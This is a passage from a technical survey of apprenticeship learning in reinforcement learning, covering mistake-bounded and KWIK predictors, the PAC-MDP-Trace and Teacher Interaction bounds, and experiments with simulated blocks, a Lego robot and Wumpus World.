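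Their standard of success, PAC-MDP-Trace, adapts an existing standard for learners without a teacher ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). A learner meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of valid traces it receives in its lifetime is at most polynomial in |M|, |A|, Rmax and 1/(1 − γ). |M| measures the size of the description of the environment's transitions and rewards, which can be far smaller than the number of states. For example, a lock with 20 two-position tumblers has over a million settings, but its description only has to list the 20 positions that open it. A PAC-MDP-Trace bound has to be polynomial in the number of tumblers, whereas R-max's bound is polynomial in the number of settings.

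If the teacher responds to every poor episode with a demonstration, a limit on the number of valid traces also limits the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the teacher's.

### Predictors that can be wrong

The learner's model comes from a mistake-bounded predictor, or MBP. MBPs extend the older mistake-bound framework, which covers only functions without noise. For each input, an MBP predicts an output and then receives a label that may be noisy. A prediction is a mistake if it differs from the true function's output by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class of possible functions.

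Any class that has an efficient KWIK learner also has an MBP. The MBP runs the KWIK learner and replaces each "I don't know" with an arbitrary guess. With high probability, the KWIK learner's own predictions are all accurate, so only the guesses can be mistakes, and the KWIK bound limits the number of guesses. The cart's table, which outputs "I don't know" at most 1,650 times, becomes a predictor that makes at most 1,650 mistakes. The MBP receives a label after every prediction, but it should pass a label to the KWIK learner only after an "I don't know", because the KWIK protocol provides labels only then.

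A mistake-bound learner needs no conversion. Its functions have no noise, and in that case the two protocols are the same.

After the substitution, the planner receives only predictions, with no indication of which are guesses and which are reliable estimates. It therefore cannot treat unknown state-action pairs optimistically, as R-max does. However, the MBP framework includes classes of functions that no KWIK learner can handle efficiently.

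At each step, the complete learner, MBP-Agent, computes the best policy under its current model, takes that policy's action and updates the model with the result. If the teacher gives a trace, the learner also updates the model with every step of the trace. Like Abbeel and Ng's learner, it is always greedy, but it can change its plan in the middle of an episode.

### Explore, exploit or explain

The proof that MBP-Agent is PAC-MDP-Trace extends Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit" argument. Call a state-action pair known if the model currently predicts its results accurately. The learner cannot identify these pairs, but the proof only requires that they exist. The lemma states that at least one of the following holds in every episode:

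- **Explore:** the learner's own run is likely to reach an unknown pair.
- **Exploit:** the learner's policy is at most ε worse than the teacher's.
- **Explain:** a trace from the teacher is likely to contain an unknown pair.

Let V_L and V_T be the true values of the learner's and the teacher's policies, and let U_L and U_T be their values in the learner's model. The predictor's accuracy settings ensure that a policy's two values differ by at most ε/2 if the policy stays among known pairs. If they differ by more, the policy has a real chance of reaching an unknown pair.

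If U_L and V_L differ by more than ε/2, the learner's own policy has such a chance, and the episode counts as exploration. If they differ by at most ε/2 and V_L is at least V_T − ε, the learner is doing nearly as well as the teacher or better, and the episode counts as exploitation.

That leaves episodes in which the model is right about the learner's policy but V_L < V_T − ε. For these,

U_T ≤ U_L ≤ V_L + ε/2 < V_T − ε/2.

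The first inequality holds because the learner chose the best policy in its model, so the teacher's policy cannot have a higher value there. The second holds because U_L is within ε/2 of V_L. The third comes from adding ε/2 to both sides of V_L < V_T − ε. The model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2. This is possible only if that policy reaches pairs where the model is wrong, and a trace of the policy will tend to include those pairs.

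For example, let V_T = 8, V_L = 6.8 and ε = 1. The model gives the learner's policy a value of at most 7.3, so it also gives the teacher's policy at most 7.3. That is at least 0.7 too low, and known pairs can account for only 0.5 of this error. For the cart that always waits, the model's value for the teacher's policy must be at least 37.8 too low.

Each step of a run or a trace also tests the predictor, so reaching an unknown pair uses up one of its limited number of mistakes. Exploring and explaining can therefore happen in only polynomially many episodes. A trace after any other episode is not valid, so the number of valid traces is also polynomial.

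"Likely" can mean a small probability here. In a 2009 analysis of R-max and related algorithms, Strehl, Li and Littman show that a learner that is not near-optimal has at least an ε/(2Vmax) chance of learning something within a fixed number of steps, where Vmax is the largest possible value. With ε = 1 and Vmax = 50, that minimum is 1 in 100. The same reasoning gives a chance of that order for a useful trace, so the bound on traces is the bound on mistakes multiplied by roughly Vmax/ε and a logarithmic factor. If the environment and the teacher's policy are both deterministic, the teacher's run from s0 is always the same, and every trace given in an "explain" episode is certain to be useful.

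Abbeel and Ng's proof relies on a long initial demonstration to make the model accurate about the teacher's policy, whereas the 2010 proof allows the model to start out wrong about it. If the model overvalues the learner's policy, the learner discovers the error by running that policy. If the model undervalues the teacher's policy, a demonstration from the teacher reveals the error.

The 2010 theorem also covers the two kinds of environment that Abbeel and Ng studied, because both have KWIK learners. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the KWIK bounds grow as |S|²|A|/ε² for finite MDPs and as n³/ε⁴ for n-dimensional linear systems. But Walsh and colleagues' learner, unlike Abbeel and Ng's, never detects that it has matched the teacher.

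### A lock with 20 tumblers

Walsh and colleagues use a combination lock to show what the teacher adds, since a learner can explore finite MDPs and linear systems efficiently alone. Suppose the lock has 20 tumblers with two positions each, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the action "unlock" brings a large reward only for the correct one. A learner exploring alone may have to try them all, and will need about 524,000 attempts on average if every combination is equally likely. With a teacher who knows the combination, the learner needs only one trace.

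A better exploration strategy would not help, because every wrong setting leaves the lock shut, so a failed attempt rules out only that setting. This is a stronger example than Langford's memorized sequence of actions, because the lock gives no sign of progress until all 20 tumblers are right.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum analyse the same problem without actions or rewards in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. The target function is positive for exactly one string of n bits. A mistake-bound learner predicts "negative" until it is wrong, and that one mistake reveals the string. A KWIK learner has to output "I don't know" for each new string until it sees the positive one, which can happen 2ⁿ − 1 times. For n = 20, the KWIK learner can therefore give 1,048,575 "I don't know" answers, while the mistake-bound learner makes at most one mistake.

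### Finding the tumblers that matter

In many problems some of the tumblers are irrelevant, and the learner does not know which. The rule for opening the lock is then a conjunction, a list of simple conditions, called literals, that must all be true. A standard mistake-bound algorithm learns conjunctions by keeping a list of the literals that were true in every positive example so far. It predicts "true" if every literal on the list is true of a new input, and "false" otherwise.

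Suppose there are five literals, and the learner sees the positive examples 10110 and 11100, where 1 means that a literal is true.

| Positive example | Literals removed | Literals still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10110 | 2 and 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 11100 | 4 | 1, 3 |

A literal that matters is true in every positive example, so the algorithm never removes it from the list. The algorithm therefore never predicts success when the result is failure. Its only possible mistake is to predict failure when the result is success, and each time it does, the positive example removes at least one irrelevant literal. With 20 literals, it can make at most 20 mistakes. The number of useful traces has the same limit, because each of them also removes at least one literal.

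If a tumbler's correct position can be either 0 or 1, the list needs two literals for each tumbler, one for each position, so a lock with 20 tumblers starts with 40 literals. The first positive example removes half of them, and the remaining 20 give a combination that works. If every tumbler matters, the learning is then complete.

Irrelevant literals on the list are often harmless. After seeing 10110, the learner in the table can already open the lock by setting tumblers 1, 3 and 4. It needs the second trace only if it cannot set all three, for example because tumbler 4 has jammed at 0. The model then predicts that the lock cannot open, the teacher opens it with 11100, and the learner removes literal 4 from the list.

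### Why "I don't know" is expensive

A KWIK learner cannot predict "false" by default, because a single wrong prediction makes the run a failure. It can answer only when every conjunction that still fits the data gives the same output. Five literals allow 2⁵ = 32 possible conjunctions, including the empty one, which is always true.

Suppose all five literals matter, and the adversary shows 00000 first, then the inputs with a single 1, then those with two, and so on. The correct answer is "false" for all 31 inputs before 11111. Each of them rules out just one more conjunction. For example, 00110 rules out only "3 and 4", because earlier inputs have already ruled out "3", "4" and the empty conjunction. The learner has to output "I don't know" for all 31. With 20 literals, the same sequence forces it to output "I don't know" 1,048,575 times.

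Positive examples are much more informative than negative ones. The positive example 10110 alone rules out every conjunction that contains literal 2 or literal 5, leaving 8 of the 32. An explorer facing a long conjunction sees almost only negative examples, but a successful trace always contains a positive one. In 2008, Li and colleagues observed that a learner can learn conjunctions with n + 1 mistakes by guessing "false", although a KWIK learner may need exponentially many answers.

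Long conjunctions cause the difficulty. If the learner knows that only two of the 20 literals matter, there are 190 possible conjunctions. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one, so the learner needs at most 189 such answers and can explore this kind of lock without help.

### Pessimism with and without a teacher

Predicting "false" by default is a form of pessimism, and in 2011 Walsh and colleagues described such defaults as "catastrophic" for a learner without a teacher. Before its first positive example, the model of the 20-tumbler lock predicts that "unlock" will fail at every setting, so a greedy learner on its own never tries it and never sees a positive example.

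When a teacher is watching, the same pessimistic default leads to a demonstration. The learner's model undervalues the teacher's policy, so the learner performs worse than the teacher, and the teacher responds with a trace that supplies the missing positive example.

As in the 2005 theorem, this protection covers performance only up to the teacher's level. Pessimism can also waste the teacher's time, because the learner may wait for traces showing what it could easily have learned by itself.

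Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, in *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, take the opposite approach for a learner that has no teacher. They assume deterministic actions and keep an optimistic model, which allows every outcome consistent with the data so far. If a good plan exists, the planner can always find one, although many of its plans may fail. Each failure shrinks the model, so the number of failures is polynomial if the model can shrink only a polynomial number of times.

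An optimistic model of the 20-tumbler lock could shrink about a million times, once for each wrong setting, so the approach gives no useful bound for this lock. Mehta and colleagues also intend the approach for tasks in which mistakes do relatively little harm. They mention flying real helicopters as a task where even a polynomial number of mistakes would be unreasonable.

### Actions with preconditions

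Conjunctions are common in planning. In STRIPS, a long-established planning language, a state is a list of facts about objects. Each action has a precondition, which is a conjunction of facts, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. For example, to put one block on another, a robot must be holding the first block, and the second must have nothing on top of it.

In *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, Walsh and Littman (2008) showed that a learner cannot in general learn STRIPS actions efficiently from raw experience, but can if the preconditions are short or if a teacher provides solution traces on demand. The 2010 paper extends the teacher-based result to actions with random effects, such as putting down a block, which might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise change nothing.

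The learner knows the possible effects of each action in advance, but not their probabilities or the action's precondition. It uses the conjunction algorithm for the preconditions and a KWIK learner for the probabilities. It can combine them because an action whose precondition is false produces a distinctive failure signal, so the learner always knows whether a result is evidence about the precondition or the probabilities. Learning the preconditions takes at most |A|·n traces, where |A| is the number of actions and n is the number of literals that could be relevant to an action.

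Some environments give no failure signal. Walsh and colleagues describe a character who moves two squares to the right on firm ground, one square on ice and none beside a wall, and who cannot go past square 5. A move from square 4 to square 5 fits both firm ground and ice, so the learner doesn't know which condition to update. But the move shows that the effect "stay in place" did not occur. So the learner can work out, for each effect, the conditions under which it does not occur, and an efficient mistake-bound algorithm exists for rules of this form. The method works only if actions have no randomness, and whether it could work with random effects was an open question in 2010.

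These results also assume that a trace records everything relevant. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. A package can move from one truck to another only if both trucks are at the same location. If the traces never name the location, a method that relies on the action's effects cannot recover this condition, because the location appears only in the precondition.

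### Taxi, blocks and a Lego robot

Walsh and colleagues first tested MBP-Agent on a simulated taxi in a 5 × 5 grid with walls, a passenger and four possible destinations. The learner had to find out how the taxi moves and when it can pick up or drop off the passenger. They compared MBP-Agent with DOORMAX, a KWIK-based explorer that was then the state of the art for this kind of problem. MBP-Agent reached optimal behaviour in fewer episodes, using 4 to 7 demonstration traces in each trial. Because the episode counts exclude these traces, the comparison shows that demonstrations help, but not how much total experience they save.

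The next experiment was a more direct test of the theory, because the learner had to discover preconditions. The simulated world had three blocks, and the actions for picking them up and putting them down were noisy. Two extra versions of these actions did nothing 80% of the time. The results are averages over 30 trials.

| Learner | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MBP-Agent | Optimal | Learned the preconditions, and to avoid the extra actions, from one trace |
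| MBP-Agent | Used the extra actions half the time | Learned the preconditions efficiently and eventually performed optimally |
| KWIK explorer that knew the preconditions | None | Performed much like MBP-Agent with the poor teacher |
| KWIK explorer that did not know them | None | Needed an inordinate amount of exploration |

The gap between the two KWIK explorers shows that the preconditions were the hard part. A learner that had them could find the probabilities without a teacher. With four blocks instead of three, MBP-Agent needed two optimal traces.

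The poor teacher's traces contained both versions of each action, so the learner could compare how often each worked and choose the better one. The optimal teacher's trace contained no extra actions. A pessimistic learner avoids actions it has never seen succeed, which worked well here because the extra actions were worse.

The last experiment used a physical robot, which Subramanian and Littman built from a Lego Mindstorms kit, with two motors for driving and a third for a gripper (*Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans*, 2010). The passenger was a Rubik's Cube, and an overhead camera tracked the positions of the cube and the robot on a platform 40 inches square. The robot could drive forwards or backwards, turn, and raise or lower the gripper. It received a reward of −1 per step until it delivered the cube. Its model predicted that an action would change nothing under any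 combination of conditions the robot had never encountered.

A person watched each episode and, if the robot had performed poorly, drove it through the task from a laptop. This continued until the robot had completed the task twice on its own from random starting positions. In the easier setting, the robot already knew what happens at the walls, so it had 6 conditions to learn about and needed 5 traces and 159 steps. In the harder setting, it also had to learn about the walls, which made 60 conditions, and it needed 10 traces and 516 steps. The harder setting had ten times as many conditions but required only twice as many traces, probably because one run passes through many conditions and a good route avoids many others.

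Subramanian and Littman report that the robot learned the taxi task from a single demonstration, so the number of traces evidently depends heavily on the setup. The stopping rule was also lenient, since a robot that succeeded 70% of the time would pass two consecutive tests nearly half the time.

The robot experiment shows that the protocol can work with a human teacher, imprecise sensors and noisy motors. It does not test the exponential advantage, because the robot knew all the possible conditions in advance and had to learn only the effects of its actions and their probabilities, a problem that an explorer could also solve efficiently.

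### Asking for help by failing

The protocol gives the learner no way to request a demonstration directly. In the STRIPS problems, when the learner's model contains no plan with any chance of reaching the goal, the learner acts randomly for H steps, or ends the episode if it can, and does so badly that the teacher provides a trace. In a simulated blocks world this only wastes time. But random control inputs could crash a helicopter before the teacher had a chance to respond, and random actions in an environment with traps could do permanent damage.

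The teacher also has to be able to judge the learner. The test used in the experiments requires the value of the learner's action, even though the teacher may never take that action or visit that state. A person watching a small robot can usually tell when it has gone the wrong way, but mistakes are harder to recognize in a task with delayed consequences.

Chance also makes the judgement harder, because validity depends on the average value of each policy and the teacher sees only one run. Even a cart that drives correctly from the yard ends up in the ditch one time in five. A teacher who reacts to this bad luck wastes effort on traces that are not valid, and the theorem does not limit their number. The teacher may also leave a poor policy uncorrected because a lucky run made it look good.

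The teacher also cannot leave after a run of successes, because the theorem limits how many valid traces the learner will receive but not when it will need them. For example, a learner that has opened the lock a thousand times will need another demonstration on the first day that tumbler 4 jams.

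## 2011: dividing the work between exploration and the teacher

Because the greedy learner of 2010 is often pessimistic by default, it relies on the teacher even for things it could easily find out alone. In 2011, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison pointed out that in a tabular environment, the number of traces it needs from the teacher can grow in proportion to |S||A|, the number of state-action pairs. A depot with 1,000 locations and 4 actions at each has 4,000 pairs, so the teacher might have to give thousands of traces, while an R-max learner would need none.

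R-max does badly on the 20-tumbler lock, however, where one trace can replace a million attempts. Walsh and colleagues wanted a learner that explores wherever exploring is efficient and uses the teacher for the rest. Such a learner needs a predictor that can output "I don't know" about some things and make predictions that may be wrong about others.

### Trading mistakes against "I don't know"

Sayedi and colleagues had studied predictors of this kind in 2010. Their protocol is the same as KWIK, except that the learner may make up to k wrong predictions. The learner aims to answer "I don't know" as few times as possible without exceeding that limit.

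Suppose a warehouse door has 12 switches and opens if at least one of certain switches is on. Such a rule is called a disjunction. The learner has to find out which switches matter, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules, including the one in which no switch matters.

If no mistakes are allowed, the learner may have to answer "I don't know" 4,095 times, because each result may eliminate only one more rule, as with conjunctions.

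Allowing a single mistake reduces this number greatly. The learner keeps the rules that still fit the data and counts how many predict each result. If the smaller group has fewer than √4,096 = 64 rules, the learner predicts what the larger group does. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", and the result then eliminates at least 64 rules, so this can happen at most 64 times before the first mistake. After a mistake, fewer than 64 rules remain, and the learner needs at most one "I don't know" for each. The total is below 128, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers it to about 90.

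Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, given only two eggs. Each test drop corresponds to an "I don't know", and each broken egg to a mistake. For a class of |H| rules and k allowed mistakes, they bound the number of "I don't know" answers by (k+1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For the door, the bound is 48 with two mistakes and 32 with three.

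The pool doubles with every extra switch, so this method soon becomes too slow. Sayedi and colleagues' faster method only sorts the switches into relevant, irrelevant and undecided.

1. If a relevant switch is on, the learner predicts that the door will open.
2. If all the switches that are on are irrelevant, it predicts that the door will stay shut.
3. In all other cases, it counts the undecided switches that are on. If there are two or more, it predicts that the door will open. If there is only one, it answers "I don't know".

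Suppose that only switches 3 and 8 matter.

| Switches on | Prediction | Result | What the learner finds out | Switches still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | Opens | Stays shut | 1, 2 and 5 are irrelevant | 9 |
| 2, 4 | "I don't know" | Stays shut | 4 is irrelevant | 8 |
| 1, 8 | "I don't know" | Opens | 8 is relevant | 7 |
| 8, 9, 10 | Opens | Opens | Nothing | 7 |
| 6, 7 | Opens | Stays shut | 6 and 7 are irrelevant | 5 |

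Each "I don't know" settles one switch, and each mistake settles at least two. With 12 switches, the learner therefore makes at most 6 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it answers "I don't know" at most 12 − 2M times. The standard mistake-bound method always guesses when unsure and can make 12 mistakes.

A further refinement lowers the limit to 4 mistakes, with at most 18 − 3M "I don't know" answers. The learner now also answers "I don't know" when exactly two undecided switches are on. If the door opens, it records that at least one of the pair is relevant. If it later finds that one is irrelevant, the other must be relevant, so a mistake that involves a pair settles an extra switch. Every mistake then settles at least three switches.

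This tradeoff has limits. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, showed that a learner can keep its mistakes below any fixed fraction of n, the number of switches, while its "I don't know" answers grow only in proportion to n. But if the mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, the "I don't know" answers must grow faster than any polynomial. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and "I don't know" answers for any class of rules by analysing prediction as a game against the adversary. They also showed what can happen when the true rule is outside the class. If the results can depart from every rule in the class on up to l inputs, then for some classes any learner with a finite number of "I don't know" answers must make at least l mistakes.

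These limits assume that an adversary chooses every input. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a milder case, in which some inputs arrive at random and an adversary inserts others. The learner isn't penalized for answering "I don't know" on an inserted input. If the learner doesn't know the random distribution and the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the learner can keep to about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) penalized "I don't know" answers over T rounds. For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 12 for the door. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that makes 100 mistakes would give roughly 1,200 penalized "I don't know" answers. For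 an exploring learner, every "I don't know" counts, because each one can lead it to experiment.

Walsh and colleagues needed a version for noisy results, which they called KWIK-MBP. With probability at least 1 − δ, a KWIK-MBP predictor outputs "I don't know" at most K times and makes at most M mistakes, where K and M are polynomial. One predictor can therefore use "I don't know" for the chance that an action succeeds and pessimistic guesses for the conditions under which the action can succeed at all.

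### Minimizing the teacher's traces

The 2011 protocol minimizes the number of traces the teacher gives, which Walsh and colleagues measure with the Teacher Interaction (TI) bound. This is the number of traces needed to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner follows a policy more than ε worse than the teacher's for only polynomially many steps between traces or after the last one. The protocol limits these poor steps but isn't designed to minimize them, because Walsh and colleagues judge a teacher's time to be far more valuable than a learner's steps.

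Any limit on valid traces under the 2010 standard is also an upper limit on the TI bound, but the TI bound can be much smaller. For example, it is zero in the depot with 4,000 state-action pairs.

Each episode of the new protocol has four stages.

1. The environment provides a start state, s0. The learner builds a model in which every "I don't know" becomes the maximal reward, as in R-max, and every other prediction stands as it is, even though it may be a mistake.
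2. The learner finds the best policy for this model and announces U_L, the value of that policy in the model.
3. The teacher compares U_L with V_T, the true value of its own policy. It gives a trace from s0 if U_L < V_T − ((k−1)/k)·ε, and the learner updates its model with every step of the trace.
4. The learner acts until the episode ends or it has taken H steps, and it updates the model and its plan after each step.

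Unlike in 2010, the trace comes before the learner's attempt, and the teacher only has to compare two numbers rather than judge the learner's actions.

The setting k, which is at least 2, determines how accurate the model has to be. If a policy stays among state-action pairs that the model predicts accurately, its value in the model must be within ε/k of its true value. To ensure this, Walsh and colleagues require rewards accurate to ε(1−γ)/(16k) and next-state probabilities accurate to ε(1−γ)²/(16kγVmax). With ε = 2, γ = 0.9, Vmax = 50 and k = 2, the next-state probabilities must be accurate to about 0.000014, which, like the earlier bounds, is useful for a proof but impractical as a setting.

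### Why every trace is useful

Let V_T = 10 and ε = 2, so the learner is good enough if the true value of its policy, V_L, is at least 8. With k = 2, the teacher gives a trace if U_L is below 9, and the model's allowed error is 1. With k = 4, the threshold is 8.5 and the allowed error is 0.5.

| Announced value, U_L | True value, V_L | k = 2 | k = 4 | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 7 | Trace | Trace | The learner is worse than the teacher, and its model undervalues the teacher's policy |
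| 8.7 | 9 | Trace | No trace | The learner is already good enough |
| 6 | 12 | Trace | Trace | The learner is better than the teacher, but its model undervalues both policies |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | No trace | No trace | The learner is good enough |
| 14 | 5 | No trace | No trace | The model greatly overvalues the learner's policy |

The proof has to show that the learner is likely to learn something from every trace, and that one that receives no trace is either good enough or able to correct itself.

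As in the 2010 proof, the model can't give the teacher's policy a higher value than the learner's policy. If U_L is below 9, the model therefore gives the teacher's policy a value below 9, although its true value is 10. This gap of more than 1 exceeds the error allowed when k = 2, so the teacher's policy must have a real chance of reaching something that the model predicts badly. With k = 4, the gap is more than 1.5 and the allowed error is only 0.5. With k = 1.5, the threshold would be 9.33 and the allowed error 1.33, so the gap might be no larger than the allowed error, and a trace might teach the learner nothing. This is why k must be at least 2.

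This argument doesn't depend on V_L. A learner that announces 8.7 when k = 2 is already good enough, but the teacher doesn't know V_L and gives a trace anyway. The trace is still likely to correct an error in the model.

When U_L is at least 9, there are three possibilities. If the model is right about the learner's policy to within 1, V_L is at least 8. If V_L is more than 1 above U_L, the learner is doing better than the teacher. If V_L is more than 1 below U_L, the learner's own run is likely to reach something that the model predicts badly, so the learner can correct the error on its own. The number of such errors is polynomial, so this last case can't recur indefinitely.

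A larger k lowers the threshold, so fewer learners receive a trace when they are already good enough. But it also requires a more accurate model, so the predictor may make more mistakes before it reaches that accuracy. Walsh and colleagues conclude that raising k can either increase or decrease the number of traces, depending on the problem.

### Only pessimistic mistakes cost a trace

Walsh and colleagues call a mistake pessimistic if it causes the model to undervalue some policy by more than ε/k. Their main theorem gives a TI bound that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the number of pessimistic mistakes.

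An "I don't know" can't add to this number, because replacing it with the maximal reward never makes a policy look worse than it is. At first, the delivery cart's learner outputs "I don't know" about everything, so its best plan has a value of 51 in the model, with a reward of 1 at the start and 5 for each of the ten steps. The teacher's policy is worth 48.8, which gives a threshold of 47.8 when ε = 2 and k = 2. The plan's value is above this threshold, so the teacher gives no trace, and the cart finds out for itself how often driving succeeds.

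With the 20-tumbler lock, the pessimistic model leads the learner to announce a value near 0, and the teacher gives a trace before the learner wastes any attempts.

The learner can also correct optimistic mistakes by itself. Suppose a robot's action "open the door" works only if a relevant switch is on, and the robot uses Sayedi and colleagues' method to predict when the action will work. If the robot tries the door with two undecided switches on and the door stays shut, it rules out both switches. Under the 2010 protocol, the teacher would instead see the robot performing badly and demonstrate how to open the door. If several undecided switches were on during the demonstration, the robot would learn nothing from it.

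The announcement prevents this waste. The robot announces a high value because its model predicts success, so the teacher lets it continue. The teacher couldn't tell from poor behaviour alone whether the robot was about to correct its own mistake or would never try the right action. Walsh and colleagues mention other announcements that might work, such as the probability of reaching the goal or even the whole model, but a single number is easy to communicate and applies to any MDP.

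### Blocks and a wumpus

The first experiment used a simulated blocks world like the one from 2010, and the teacher again used the unreliable versions of the actions half the time. The learners had to find both the preconditions and the probabilities.

The KWIK explorer always announced a high value, so it never received a trace and again spent a long time testing preconditions. The 2010 learner learned the preconditions from its first trace but kept receiving traces for several more episodes, because its pessimistic model prevented it from learning the probabilities through exploration.

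The new learner usually needed one trace to learn the preconditions, and then learned the probabilities by exploring on its own. In 30 trials there were two exceptions, at episodes 5 and 19, when an unlucky run of results made the learner's value estimate too low and the teacher stepped in again. The new learner also learned the probabilities faster than the 2010 learner, because it deliberately tried what it didn't know, while the teacher's traces often repeated what the 2010 learner had already seen.

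The second experiment used a variant of Wumpus World, a standard test problem in which an agent hunts a monster called the wumpus. The variant had five locations in a row. The learner could move, shoot arrows or pick berries, and it lost 5 points per step while the wumpus was alive and gained 2 for picking a berry. The chance of killing the wumpus depended on the exact positions of the learner and the wumpus, so exploring every combination was impractical. The teacher hunted as well as possible but ignored the berries.

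Walsh and colleagues gave the learner an optimistic predictor for rewards and a mostly pessimistic one for the effects of actions, which predicted no change when it had little data. The learner soon found the berries by exploring, but its announced value fell sharply because its model now predicted that picking berries was the only useful thing it could do. Once the value fell below the threshold, the teacher gave traces of hunting, starting at episode 2 and tapering off by about episode 10. The learner ended with an optimal policy, better than the teacher's, that killed the wumpus and picked berries.

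Of the other learners, the KWIK explorer spent most of its time on unproductive experiments, and the 2010 learner quickly learned to hunt but rarely learned to pick berries.

Both experiments show that dividing the work can succeed, but Walsh and colleagues, rather than the learner, chose which parts of each problem to give to an optimistic predictor and which to a pessimistic one. If they had used a pessimistic predictor for the rewards, the learner might never have tried the berries, and the teacher would not have demonstrated them.

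### Watching instead of announcing

If a learner cannot announce its value, the teacher can watch m episodes from the same start state, average the rewards, and use the result to decide whether to give a trace.

In the first part of the m episodes, the learner explores what Walsh and colleagues call its zone of tractable exploration, a name that echoes the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. This is the part of the environment in which the learner, with its current knowledge, can reach good behaviour after polynomially many poor steps. Each episode might contain only one poor step, so the learner may need as many episodes as there are poor steps. In the remaining episodes, the teacher measures V_L to within ε/k.

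Because this measurement has its own error, k must now be at least 4. With V_T = 10, ε = 2 and k = 4, the teacher gives a trace if the measured value is below 8.5. The true value is then below 9, and the learner's model, which may be wrong by another 0.5, estimates the value of its policy at less than 9.5. The model must therefore undervalue the teacher's policy by more than 0.5, which is just enough to make the trace useful.

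The TI bound stays the same, but the learner has to wait m episodes for each trace. If the total reward in an episode ranges from 0 to 20, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,950 episodes to measure V_L to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, in addition to the episodes for exploring. The TI bound doesn't count the time the teacher spends watching, so this version saves the teacher's time only if someone or something else can record the scores.

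### Choosing when to ask and what to show

The learner can also free the teacher from watching by making the comparison itself. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras describe REX-D, a robot learner that explores on its own and asks the teacher to demonstrate an action only when it can find no plan for reaching its goal and has nothing nearby left to explore. It also looks for changes to the current state that would make a plan possible and reports them, so that the teacher knows what kind of action is missing, which the teacher could not learn from a single announced value.

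REX-D's only criterion is whether it can reach the goal. *V-MIN* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015) adds a minimum value, Vmin, to R-max. The planner treats "ask the teacher" as an extra action worth Vmin, so the learner asks only when no other plan, even an optimistic one, has an expected value of at least Vmin. In a simulated task of clearing a table, the learner requested an average of 1.39 demonstrations with Vmin = 1.2, 5.34 with Vmin = 2.2 and 8.09 with Vmin = 3.2. The teacher can also start with a low Vmin and raise it later, which took about the same total number of demonstrations.

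The teacher can also choose what to demonstrate. In the 2010 and 2011 protocols, the teacher repeats one fixed policy, which may not be informative. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, give the example of billiards, where an expert sets up each shot to make the next one easy, so a student who only watches rarely sees a difficult shot. They designed a teacher that picks highly informative examples to teach the whole model, not just a good policy. In the earlier example with five literals, where only 1 and 3 matter, the learner needed two positive examples, 10110 and 11100. If the teacher had chosen 10100, the learner would have needed only one. Walsh and Goschin found that computing the best way to teach is often intractable, so their algorithm approximates it.

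In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also considered whether the teacher could help. They trained a small language model to operate websites, with the larger GPT-4o as its teacher. The small model tries each task first. If it fails, the system uses the teacher's record on similar failures to estimate whether the teacher would succeed, and skips the request if success seems unlikely. Together with a method for selecting the most useful parts of each demonstration, this reduced requests to the teacher by 22.6% on average, with a comparable success rate. The teacher itself completed only 84 tasks in one set of 125, so some requests were bound to be wasted. The 2011 protocol doesn't need such a test, because its teacher follows its usual policy, and a trace is useful whenever the learner's model undervalues that policy.

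### Cheap mistakes and costly teachers

Minimizing traces makes sense when the learner's mistakes do little harm and the teacher's time is scarce, as with simulated blocks. Neither the protocol nor V-MIN protects the learner where exploration is dangerous. In one test of V-MIN, a simulated car had a 35% chance of a flat tyre whenever it moved, and the shortest road had no spare tyres. V-MIN always learned to take a longer road with spares, but only after discovering the dead ends on the short one. After each dead end, the next episode began with a working car.

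In the 2011 protocol, the announcement can keep the teacher from helping when the danger is greatest. Suppose the delivery cart's back gate opens onto a quay, and any cart that goes through it sinks. While the predictor outputs "I don't know" about the gate, the model assigns it the maximal reward, so the learner announces a value of 51. Because this is above the teacher's threshold of 47.8, the teacher gives no trace and the cart drives into the water. The table predictor described earlier needs 275 observations of each state-action pair, even at a loose accuracy of 0.1, so the learner could lose 275 carts before its model stopped favoring the gate. The theorem counts these losses as exploration, and their number is polynomial.

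## From 2012: data that covers a good policy in place of optimism

The 2011 learner is optimistic wherever its predictor outputs "I don't know". A line of work that began in 2012 drops both the optimism and the "I don't know" output, and relies on the teacher's data to cover the states a good policy visits. It also drops the 2005 theorem's assumption that some setting of the model's coefficients makes it exactly right.

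### When no model is exactly right

In the 2005 proof, the true coefficients fit all the data as well as the noise allows, so data from failed trials cannot make the model worse where the teacher flew. If no coefficients are exactly right, the fitted model is a compromise that depends on where the data come from. Suppose the teacher supplies 100 observations at the start and the learner adds 100 in each round. After 49 rounds, the teacher's share of the data is 2%. The best overall fit may then be poor along the teacher's route, so the model may undervalue the teacher's policy. More of the learner's own data will not correct that.

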